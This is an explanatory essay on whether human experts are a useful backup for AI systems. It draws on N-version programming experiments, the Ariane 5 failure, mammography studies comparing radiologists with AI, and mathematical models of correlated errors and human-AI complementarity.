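# Human experts as a backup for AI: do people and machines make different mistakes?

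## What does it mean to keep people as a backup for AI?

As AI systems take on work that doctors, programmers and forecasters used to do alone, organisations have to decide whether to keep human experts in that work, and for what purpose. One argument for keeping them comes from reliability engineering, the study of how to build dependable systems from imperfect parts. According to this argument, people and AI systems make mistakes on different cases, so a person can catch errors that a second AI would repeat. The argument is weaker the more their mistakes overlap, and the overlap may grow once people have worked beside AI for years.

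In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 454 women treated at Seoul National University Hospital for cancer in one breast who later developed it in the other. They ran a commercial AI program on the women's mammograms (breast X-rays) and compared its results with the reports radiologists had written at the time. The program found 271 of the cancers and the radiologists found 243, but they were not all the same cancers.

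| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 205 | 66 |
| AI missed it | 38 | 145 |

The radiologist and the program are two *channels*, separate routes to the same judgement. Having more than one channel is *redundancy*, which means the whole system need not fail when one channel does. For 104 of these women, redundancy could have helped, because one channel found a cancer that the other missed. The 145 cancers that both missed are *joint failures*. If the two channels had missed cancers independently, we would expect only about 85 joint failures, so something made them fail together. Engineers call that a *common cause*, and the most likely one here is the image. Some tumours do not show on a mammogram, and doctors found them by ultrasound, MRI or physical examination instead.

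A channel's *failure mode* is its characteristic way of going wrong, visible in the kinds of case on which it errs. The radiologists and the AI tended to miss different kinds of case. Of the cancers that only the radiologists found, 68% were in women who had had breast-conserving surgery, compared with 41% of those that only the AI found. Jung and colleagues suggest that radiologists are better at reading tissue that an operation has distorted. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* reports a difference in size among 26 cancers on which human and AI readings had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, and those the people missed had a median size of 21 mm. The numbers of cancers are small, and another program might well have other weaknesses.

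Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treated the human reader and an earlier generation of mammography software as one redundant system. They separated two benefits of a second look. The first is repetition, which helps because attention lapses at random and the same lapse seldom happens twice. The second is diversity. Every reader and every algorithm also has systematic weaknesses, and a second reader or program helps with those only if its own weaknesses are different. A program that is mediocre overall can therefore be worth having if it is good at detecting the cancers that people find hardest.

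### Copies, and programs written apart

An identical backup helps when a part wears out or breaks at random, but not when the design is faulty, because both copies have the same fault. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two units for measuring its position and movement, with identical hardware and software, one active and one ready to take over. On its first flight, in June 1996, both shut down about 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software tried to convert a number too large for its intended format. The engineers had reused the code from Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced such a number. When the active unit failed, the computer could not switch to the spare, which had failed for the same reason 72 milliseconds earlier. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

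The natural remedy is to have different people write the second program. In *N-version programming*, several teams work from one specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all their versions and uses the majority answer. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, they would fail together on only one in a million.

In 1986 the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work and gave them a specification that an earlier experiment had helped clear of ambiguities.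 Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million more and checked the answers against those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

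The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways that can happen. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. In Knight and Leveson's first analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the teaching at one university cannot explain them. One explanation they offered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who have never met make mistakes in the same places.

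Defenders of the method objected, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and his former students. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes N-version programming as a disciplined process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules to isolate the teams. The critics argued that, by this standard, Knight and Leveson had measured only casual classroom work. They thought 200 acceptance tests were too few and a six-page specification was too small to allow real diversity. In their own UCLA study, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

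Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They had isolated their programmers under the same rules as UCLA, and some of the programmers were also 3,000 miles apart. UCLA's specification was longer, at 64 pages, because it prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less freedom to differ. On the rarity of identical faults, they replied that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA papers reported no test for this. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by a group led by NASA, had since run such a test on 20 programs developed much as UCLA's were, and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

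The reply holds up on the central point. The critics had offered reasons why better-managed teams might fail independently, but no measurement showing that they did. Knight and Leveson conceded that using students as programmers was a weakness of every experiment of this kind, including their own. One of their programmers, though, had more than ten years of professional experience and still shared failures with a student who had none. They also limited their conclusion to one application, and claimed only that N-version programming may provide less benefit than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, later added that no experiment could justify assuming independence for life-critical software, where failures must be extremely rare.

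*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI coding agents in place of the students. Agents from five suppliers were given the original specification and produced 48 working programs. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against an expected 115. Majority voting among three programs still helped a good deal, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but it removed the unusual errors and not the common ones. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio only 419, which is also the number of inputs on which programs failed together within each of the three programming languages used.

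So systems developed separately can still fail on the same cases. A radiologist and a neural network also developed separately, but that alone is no evidence that they fail on different cases.

### The argument in premises

The case for human backups rests on four premises.

1. AI systems share failures: where one goes wrong, another is likely to go wrong too.
2. People fail on other cases.
3. A second channel with different errors reduces joint failures.
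4. When the channels disagree, someone can tell which is right.

If all four hold, an organisation that relies on AI has reason to keep people who can do the same work. A fifth premise threatens the argument:

5. People who work with AI, and learn from it, come to share its errors.

Each of these premises needs its own kind of evidence. To find out whether AI systems share failures, researchers run many models on the same tasks and count how often they fail together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, did this with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models helped, but buying from several companies is a weak safeguard on its own.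 *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which models from different providers picked the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. The premise that AI systems share failures looks sound, though a second AI can still help.

It is harder to show that people fail on different cases from AI, because this requires people and AI systems to work separately on the same material. An obvious objection is that people also share textbooks and habits, and the coincident failures Knight and Leveson found were all human. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) replies that people don't need to be independent of one another, as long as a person's errors overlap with the machine's less than another machine's would. There is some evidence for this comparative claim. In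 *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake images offered as legal evidence, people's right and wrong answers correlated with any one AI model's at 0.26 to 0.34, while the models' answers correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84. The stronger claim that human and AI errors are unrelated looks false, since *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a positive correlation between the errors of human and AI forecasters.

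The third premise rests more on probability than on experiment. A human-AI pair fails outright only when both miss the same thing. Radpour (2026) makes this point in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* while arguing for the reverse arrangement, in which AI is the backup for tired laboratory workers. The size of the reduction in failures has to be measured, because it depends on how much the errors overlap. In Seoul, the radiologists found 38 of the 183 cancers that the AI missed, about one in five.

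Those 38 findings by radiologists help patients only if somebody acts on them despite the AI's all-clear. The rule or person that settles such a disagreement is the *arbitration*, and it can be tested only on cases where the channels differ. One crude rule in screening is to call the woman back if either channel raises an alarm. That would have caught all 104 cancers found by only one channel. It would also have added false alarms, since the AI flagged 28 of 454 women without a new cancer, including 25 whom the radiologists had read as clear. Many decisions do not allow such a rule. For example, when the channels recommend incompatible treatments, a doctor cannot follow both.

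People would be a less useful backup if their errors *converged* with the AI's, meaning that they came to fall on the same cases, whether or not people made more of them. Radpour counts errors that coincide because people defer to a wrong AI as the most dangerous kind. Ghanem makes the more general point that independence is a property of the person and the machine together, so someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, however well they would have judged alone. In 2003, Strigini and colleagues thought that readers might grow complacent about the software's prompts over time, or might get better at spotting its failures. Finding out which happens requires experiments in which only some people see the AI's answers, tests of the same people working alone afterwards, and long records from professions in which AI arrived at a known date.

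None of these premises requires the second channel to be human. Ghanem makes this objection most forcefully and concedes much of it. A program that checks code against fixed rules, or a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, does not share a language model's blind spots, and it may be a better check than a person for the faults it covers. Neither can establish whether the specification itself is right. The case for people is strongest where no mechanical check exists, as in reading a scan or forecasting an election.

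### Standby or checker

"Backup" can mean two jobs. A standby does the work when the AI is unavailable, for example during an outage or after a regulator has withdrawn it. A checker works while the AI is running and catches its errors. The Airbus A310, one of Knight and Leveson's examples, has both kinds of backup. Two separately written programs control the movable surfaces on the wings and act as checks on each other, because the system disconnects when their outputs differ by more than a set amount. Standby procedures then allow the aircraft to fly on and land. If both programs had the same fault, their outputs would agree, so the system would not disconnect and the standby procedures would not be used.

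Making different mistakes from the AI matters mainly when a person is checking its work. If a hospital's AI goes offline, a radiologist with exactly the same blind spots can keep the service going at its usual quality. But a standby with the same blind spots doesn't help when the input causes the failure. On Ariane 5, the main and spare units both received the data that caused the trouble, so the spare would have processed the same number with the same code.

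A standby mainly needs skill, so the danger is *deskilling*, the loss of ability through disuse. Ghanem recalls Bainbridge's observation from four decades ago that as automation becomes more reliable, people have to step in less often but in harder situations, and with less practice. A checker can practise daily and still fail through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer against one's own judgement or the evidence. The two roles differ most when human and AI judgements converge. A radiologist who has learned to read scans just as the AI does, and just as accurately, is no worse as a standby but almost useless as a checker.

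## How much does a backup lose when its errors overlap with the AI's?

A person can correct an AI only on cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right. The share of such cases depends on the AI's error rate p, the person's error rate q, and the *error correlation* φ (phi), which measures how strongly the two tend to err on the same cases.

To see how, score each case 1 if the AI gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and score the person in the same way. The AI's scores then have mean p and variance p(1−p), and the person's have mean q and variance q(1−q). Multiplying the two scores gives 1 only when both are wrong, so the mean of the products is the joint failure rate. The covariance of the scores is that mean minus pq, and φ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

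joint failure rate = pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term is the overlap expected from chance alone, and the second is the extra overlap due to shared causes. For the 454 cancers in the Seoul study, of which the AI missed 40% and the radiologists 46%, φ is 0.54.

Suppose an AI errs on 5% of cases and a person errs on 10%. Realistic values to try for φ are 0.4 and 0.6. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.41 between people and AI models and 0.60 between two AI models.

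| Backup | Backup's error rate | φ | Both wrong | Share of the AI's errors the backup gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10% | 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Person | 10% | 0.4 | 3.1% | 38% |
| Person | 10% | 0.6 | 4.4% | 12% |
| Second AI | 5% | 0.6 | 3.1% | 38% |

If the person's errors were independent of the AI's, the person would catch nine in ten of the AI's mistakes. At φ = 0.4 the person catches fewer than four in ten, and at φ = 0.6 about one in nine. The second AI makes half as many errors as the person, but a larger share of them coincide with the first AI's, so it leaves the same 3.1% of cases wrong as the person does at φ = 0.4. A less accurate person can therefore be as good a backup as a more accurate machine, but only if the person's errors overlap less with the AI's. If the second AI also had φ = 0.4, it would leave only 2.2% wrong and be the better choice.

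All these figures assume that whenever the person or the AI is right, somebody picks the right answer. Shi and colleagues call this an oracle router. Real arbitration is less accurate. In the example with φ = 0.4, the AI is right in almost four out of five disagreements, so always siding with the person would double the error rate.

With error rates of 5% for the AI and 10% for the person, φ cannot exceed 0.69, the value it reaches when the person shares every one of the AI's errors. A φ of 0.6 is therefore close to the worst case, though it may look moderate on a scale that seems to run to 1. The lowest possible φ is about −0.08, where the errors never coincide. Reaching that point from independent errors (φ = 0) would lower the rate of shared errors by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the benefit comes from bringing φ down towards zero.

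Overlap multiplies joint failures by a larger factor when both channels are more accurate. Suppose the error rates fall from 5% and 10% to 0.5% and 1%, and φ stays at 0.4. Joint failures fall to 0.29%, which is 57 times the rate expected if the errors were independent, compared with six times at the higher error rates.

φ might not stay the same if the channels improved. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, compared the failure rate of an average program with that of three programs voting. When they discarded the worst of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs one by one, the advantage of voting grew, unevenly, from a factor of 19 to as much as 92. They found the opposite in the NASA experiment with 20 programs, where voting cut failures by factors of 64 and 12 in the two test conditions where the programs failed most, and by factors of only 2 to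 5 in the other four. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but together they rule out a general assumption that better channels overlap less or that they overlap more.

### Hard cases

Knight and Leveson's explanation for shared errors, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, can be stated exactly. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, did so in a way that applies well beyond software. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that would fail on it, which is a measure of how hard the input is. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

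joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard. When it is positive, even programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than they would by chance, because one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, and the other program is more likely to fail on a hard input.

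Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins, tossed together under one of two conditions chosen at random. Each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under the other. Each comes up tails half the time overall, but both come up tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if their results were independent. The effect is small because the two conditions are not very different.

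The loss is much larger when most cases are easy and a few are very hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every program handles it correctly. The other four are rare, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each. A program picked at random fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs picked independently fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the 0.0034% expected if their failures were independent. In the formula above, φ is 0.64, even though no program was copied from another.

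The value of φ therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as the pair of channels. If an AI and a person each err independently on half of 1,000 hard cases, φ is 0. Adding 9,000 easy cases that neither gets wrong raises φ to 0.47, even though the AI and the person have not changed. The person's *accuracy where the AI fails*, the share of the AI's wrong cases on which the person is right, stays at 50%. This figure is often better for comparing studies, since adding cases that the AI gets right does not affect it.

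The structure of a task can also make unrelated faults show up together. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor whose output depended on whether at least one of several conditions held. If a program computed one condition wrongly, the mistake usually made no difference because another condition was true, and it showed only when all the others were false. The same inputs therefore exposed unrelated faults in different programs. Bishop points out that Knight and Leveson's missile task contains many such conditions, which could have raised joint failures to ten or a hundred times the rate expected if the programs failed independently. Their experiment may have been close to a worst case in this respect, but the NASA programs also failed together, even though they had little scope for this effect.

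Adding more channels of the same kind does not solve the hard cases. If 60% of the possible programs fail on some input, as in one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, adding programs to a majority vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The same limit applies to panels of AI judges. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 language models make accept-or-reject decisions on four kinds of task, such as checking facts and reviewing code. They estimated the correlation between the hidden scores behind two models' votes, which is higher than φ for the same votes. It averaged about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. In their mathematical model, a majority vote among judges that are each 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.6, would still be wrong on about 14% of cases however many judges took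 part. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority answer gave almost no improvement, because the three runs were nearly identical.

### Channels that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats both channels as draws from one population, which may be a fair description of two similar AI models. A person and an AI are less alike. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to channels produced by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances that channels A and B fail on case x, then:

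joint failure rate = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. A and B fail together less often than independent channels would if the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and more often if the same cases are hard for both.

Negative covariance does occur. In the reactor programs that Bishop describes, a fault in one program always produced a wrong 1 and a fault in the other always produced a wrong 0. Only one of those answers could be wrong on any given input, so the two faults never caused failures together. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The negative example they cite came from a rather contrived experiment in which researchers had planted the errors, and the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment gave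 a positive covariance.

Even with a positive covariance, a different kind of channel can be better than another of the same kind, provided it is good enough. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method may fail mostly on different cases from the best method, yet be so unreliable that it also fails on many of the best method's bad cases. Two programs built with the best method would then be the safer pair. Conversely, two second-rate methods may make a better pair than the two best methods if their weaknesses differ enough. These results hold only for systems in which one correct channel is sufficient. When three channels vote and the majority wins, using different methods can make the system worse, even if each method is equally reliable on its own.

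### A radiologist and a detection tool

Strigini and colleagues applied this reasoning to a radiologist using software that marks suspicious features on a mammogram. The software helps the radiologist notice signs of cancer, but the radiologist must then judge without its help whether they are serious enough to recall the woman for tests.

They began with a *parallel* model, which follows the intended procedure. The radiologist examines the films unaided, then looks at the software's marks and reconsiders. The signs go unnoticed only if both miss them:

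P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(radiologist misses) + covariance

This is the same covariance as in Littlewood and Miller's formula. It is positive if radiologists and the software tend to overlook the same cancers. A radiologist who notices the signs can still misjudge them.

The difficulty is that radiologists may not work this way. Someone who knows that the software's marks are coming may search the films less carefully, and in practice nobody can observe where noticing ends and judging begins. Strigini and colleagues therefore proposed a *sequential* model, in which the radiologist sees the films and the marks together. It makes no assumption about how the marks affect the radiologist. For each class of cancers, it needs only the software's failure rate and two failure rates for the radiologist, one for when the software has marked the cancer and one for when it has missed it.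 They illustrated it with invented but realistic numbers:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Radiologist misses it when the software has marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Radiologist misses it when the software has not | 18% | 90% |

Overall, the radiologist misses 18.9% of cancers. Suppose engineers can cut the software's failures to a tenth, but for only one class of cancer. Improving the software on difficult cancers reduces the overall miss rate to 17.1%, while improving it on easy cancers reduces the rate only to 18.7%, even though easy cancers are nine times as common. This is because a missing mark raises the radiologist's failure rate by 50 percentage points on difficult cancers but has little effect on easy ones.

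The 18.9% has three parts. Even with perfect software, the radiologist would miss 16.6% of the cancers. The software's average failure rate multiplied by the average effect of a failure adds 0.9 points. The remaining 1.4 points are a covariance, which arises because the software fails most often on the cancers where its failures do the most harm. A calculation based only on the averages would therefore leave out more than half of the 2.3 points that the software's failures add.

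Strigini and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for the 50-point gap. Radiologists may rely on the software's marks and go wrong without them. Or the "difficult" class may mix cancers that both the radiologists and the software usually find with cancers that both usually miss, which would produce the gap even if radiologists ignored the software. Any φ measured on people who have seen the AI's answer is ambiguous in the same way, because it combines the difficulty of the cases with the AI's influence.

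### Agreement and shared error

It is tempting to measure overlap by counting how often two judges agree, but accurate judges agree often simply because both are right. On questions with two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = 1 − p − q + 2 × joint failure rate

A higher agreement rate does not mean that two judges' errors overlap more. Two judges who each err independently on 1% of cases agree 98% of the time. Two others who each err on 20% of cases, with correlated errors (φ = 0.6), agree only 87% of the time but are wrong together on nearly 14% of cases.

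A fair measure must therefore compare joint failures with the number expected by chance from the error rates. Nogueira and colleagues do this for AI-written programs. If one program fails 20 out of 100 tests and another fails 30, they should share about six failures by chance. Only failures beyond those six are evidence of a common cause, so poor programs do not count as correlated merely because they fail often. The correlations in *Can You Trust What You See?*, the study of fake legal evidence, also avoid the problem because they compare whether each judge was right, not which answer each gave.

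While the system is in use, nobody yet knows the right answer, but a disagreement between the expert and the AI can prompt someone to check the case. If only two answers are possible, the expert and the AI always agree when both are wrong, so nothing prompts a check. They can disagree while both are wrong if there are more possible answers. The disagreement then shows that the case needs checking, although choosing between their two answers would not help.

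### How unequal can the partners be?

The example at the start paired an AI with a person who made twice as many errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how unequal the two can be before a mixed pair loses its advantage. Their standard differs from complementarity as defined here. A person and a machine together must do better than two people together and better than two machines together. This standard suits an organisation deciding whether its second channel should be human.

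They did not assume perfect arbitration. In their model, a person and a machine each have a degree of confidence in every possible answer, and a statistical rule combines these into one decision. Let h be the strength of the person's signal, meaning how far their confidence favours the right answer relative to random noise, and let m be the machine's. Let ρ be the correlation between the person's and the machine's noise, ρ_H that between two people, and ρ_M that between two machines. The mixed pair wins if and only if:

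(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²) is greater than both 2h² / (1 + ρ_H) and 2m² / (1 + ρ_M)

If the person and the machine are equally good, this condition is met when ρ is lower than both ρ_H and ρ_M. If they are unequal, the weaker partner needs a minimum strength that depends on the correlations. Steyvers and colleagues plotted the condition for values close to those in their image-recognition experiment, with ρ at 0.33, ρ_H at 0.62 and ρ_M at 0.71. At these values, for a question with two possible answers, a machine with 95% accuracy needs a human partner with at least about 88%. The person in the opening example, at 90%, would just qualify. If the machine improves to 99%, the person needs about 95%. Even if the person's noise were completely uncorrelated with the machine's, a machine with 95% accuracy would need a partner with about 75%.

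As AI systems become more accurate, a person whose accuracy stays the same will eventually be a worse backup than a second AI, even if the person makes different mistakes. This may not happen if the AI systems' errors also become more alike.

A person who falls below the minimum can still help, because the minimum compares them with a second machine, not with a machine working alone. The same formula shows that adding a person to a single machine increases the square of the combined signal strength by (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²). This is zero only if h equals ρm, so in principle even a weak partner almost always adds something. When h is smaller than ρm, the ideal rule counts the person's confidence in an answer against that answer, because that confidence mostly reveals noise that the machine shares. Nobody could use such a rule without knowing the strengths and correlations precisely.

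### When the AI's quality is uncertain

Organisations seldom have that knowledge. AI models change every few months, and people use them on tasks where they have no track record. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* considers a forecaster who knows how accurate their own forecasts are and can see how closely an AI's forecasts resemble them, but does not know how well the AI predicts actual outcomes. The paper examines when this person can be certain of doing better with the AI than alone, whatever the AI's true quality within a plausible range.

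A sufficient condition is that the AI has at least some minimum relation to the truth and that its errors do not correlate positively with the person's. If the errors do correlate positively, a guarantee is still possible, but only when:

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is noise)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. A better forecaster has a smaller noise share, and the guarantee then holds only with less shared error. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat the person alone only when the person's forecasts were noisier than the AI's.

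For a well-calibrated forecaster, the condition for a guaranteed improvement is simply that the AI's covariance with the truth is certain to exceed its covariance with the forecaster's predictions. Suppose the covariance with the predictions is 0.3, and the covariance with the truth could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. At 0.6, the AI would add a good deal of new information. At 0.2, much of its resemblance to the forecaster would be shared error, and giving it weight would make the predictions worse. Since the forecaster cannot tell which value is right, no rule for weighting the AI guarantees an improvement. A rule could guarantee one if the forecaster established that the covariance with the truth was at least 0.4.

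With full knowledge, by contrast, almost any new information in the AI's forecasts would be useful, much as in Steyvers and colleagues' model. The paper proves similar results for yes-or-no investment decisions, and shows that the guarantee for uncorrelated or negatively correlated errors holds even when distributions are not bell-shaped. But errors in the paper's own forecasting data are positively correlated, so this guarantee usually does not apply. The paper also requires improvement in every plausible case. Someone willing to accept an improvement on average could use the AI more freely.

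The mathematics is the same whichever forecaster is human, so an organisation that relies on an AI with a known record can apply the same test to human experts when it is unsure how good they are. It can be certain of gaining from the experts only if it knows that their forecasts follow the truth more closely than they follow the AI's forecasts.

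## Why would people and AI systems fail on different cases, or on the same ones?

How much a person's errors overlap with an AI's depends on whether the same cases are hard for both. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) draws on research in psychology and computer science to list the ways human and machine judgement differ. It sorts them by stage: how the person or AI defines the task, what information it receives, how it processes that information, and what it produces.

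People and AI systems can fail on different cases because a model may be trained to predict something slightly different from what people care about. Rastogi and colleagues cite a tool that hospitals used to predict which patients needed more care. Need is hard to measure, so the tool used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in, which contributed to worse decisions for black patients than for white ones. A nurse who judges need directly could avoid that mistake, but a second model trained on the same costs would probably repeat it.

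### Information that only one of them has

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula predicts from a professor's age, subject and personality that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so anyone who knows about the injury can make a better prediction.

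Doctors and judges often notice things that are hard to enter in a database. A doctor sees how ill a patient looks, and a judge forms an impression of a defendant in court. People can also gather more information. Rastogi and colleagues describe staff who screen reports of child maltreatment and can call others involved in a case, while the model that assists them can only recommend whether to investigate.

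Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much such private information helps people estimate house prices. They trained a model on each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but gave it no photographs. Then 101 people recruited online each estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw the model's estimates and gave final answers. All of them had the data the model used, and 48 also saw a photograph of each house.

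| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| The better of the two on each house | $120,085 | $101,110 |
| Person's final answer | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The third row shows the error that would remain if someone could always pick the better estimate. This error was about $19,000 lower when people had the photograph, which Hemmer and colleagues interpret as fewer shared errors. Part of the drop may just reflect better human estimates, since the photograph also made people more accurate. The photograph made people more useful alongside the model, even though their own estimates were still much less accurate than the model's. Only people with the photograph gave final answers that were significantly better than the model's.

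Private information can also be on the machine's side. A driver cannot see the laser measurements that a driving assistant uses, for example.

In a simulation by Rastogi and colleagues, a person and a model each knew some of ten relevant facts. When they had no facts in common, the best joint answer tended to blend their estimates in every case. When they shared most of the facts, the best joint answer more often followed only one of them. A partner with separate information can therefore improve many answers a little and also correct the occasional large mistake.

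### Different experience

A model usually learns one task from a great many examples, each described by the same limited set of facts. A person has seen fewer examples but knows a lot about the rest of the world, including what causes what. According to Rastogi and colleagues, this causal knowledge often helps people with unfamiliar cases, though it can also lead them to false conclusions from a few examples.

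Without such knowledge, a model can learn the wrong lesson from its data. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) mentions a skin cancer program, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate surgical skin markings with melanoma. As a result, its rate of false alarms rose by 40% in a test on outside data. A dermatologist knows that another doctor drew those marks. A program for detecting pneumonia made a similar mistake by exploiting differences between hospitals in how common the disease was.

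A second experiment by Hemmer and colleagues shows how much training can change which cases a model gets wrong. They trained two versions of the same network to recognise objects in distorted pictures. The first learned from the correct labels alone. The second also used one person's answer for each training picture, in a way that encouraged it to get the pictures people find hard right. They then showed 144 people 15 test pictures, chosen so that each version got four wrong but the two erred on different pictures.

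On their own, people got about 30% of the pictures wrong. They were right on only 24% of the pictures the first network got wrong, but on 93% of those the second got wrong. The correlation between human and network errors (φ) was about 0.6 for the first network and −0.3 for the second. When people saw the network's answers before giving their final ones, their error rate was 25% with the first network and 15% with the second.

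The negative correlation is partly due to the choice of pictures, so it shows only that such a correlation is possible. The second network was also less accurate, getting 34% of the full set of test pictures wrong, compared with 27% for the first. Still, both networks had the same design and learned from the same pictures, so a model's design and training pictures don't fully determine which cases it gets wrong.

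### Fine detail in mammograms

A person and a neural network may rely on different parts of an image even when they reach the same answer. Makino and colleagues investigated this by blurring mammograms, which removes fine detail but leaves larger shapes. Ten radiologists read the same 720 examinations, each at one of nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Five trained copies of a neural network read every examination at all nine levels.

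In an experiment by Makino and colleagues, blurring images barely affected radiologists' judgements of soft tissue lesions, such as masses, but it made the networks less confident and less able to tell cancers from other cases. The networks were evidently using fine detail that the radiologists did not need. Blurring made both do worse on microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), so the experiment could not show whether they used different features there. Pooling the two kinds of lesion would have made radiologists and networks look about equally sensitive to blurring.

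They then asked seven radiologists to mark the most suspicious regions in 120 of the examinations. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those regions harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the detail the networks used was therefore outside the regions the radiologists had marked.

The networks may have been using meaningful information, since fine detail in mammograms can help people too. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) showed 34 expert radiologists mammograms with the coarse structure removed. At two of the four filter settings, the radiologists became better at picking out apparently normal mammograms of women who would develop cancer two to three years later. Networks trained on blurred images from the start distinguished soft tissue cancers about as well as those trained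 on sharp ones, which suggests that they don't need fine detail for that task. But detail that is unnecessary for recognising a visible lesion may still be an early sign of cancer.

People and AI systems can rely on different features and still make the same errors. If a tumour is so faint that both its outline and its texture are hard to see, a radiologist who looks for the outline and a network that relies on the texture will both miss it. The blurring experiment shows that radiologists and networks would fail differently on blurred images, but not how often they fail together on sharp ones. It also included only 30 cases of malignant soft tissue lesions.

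### Lapses and blind spots

People are inconsistent. Rastogi and colleagues cite studies in medicine, psychology and finance in which the same expert, given the same case twice, sometimes reached different conclusions. Tiredness and the time of day can affect a person's judgment. By contrast, a standard model gives the same output for the same input every time, even when that output is wrong.

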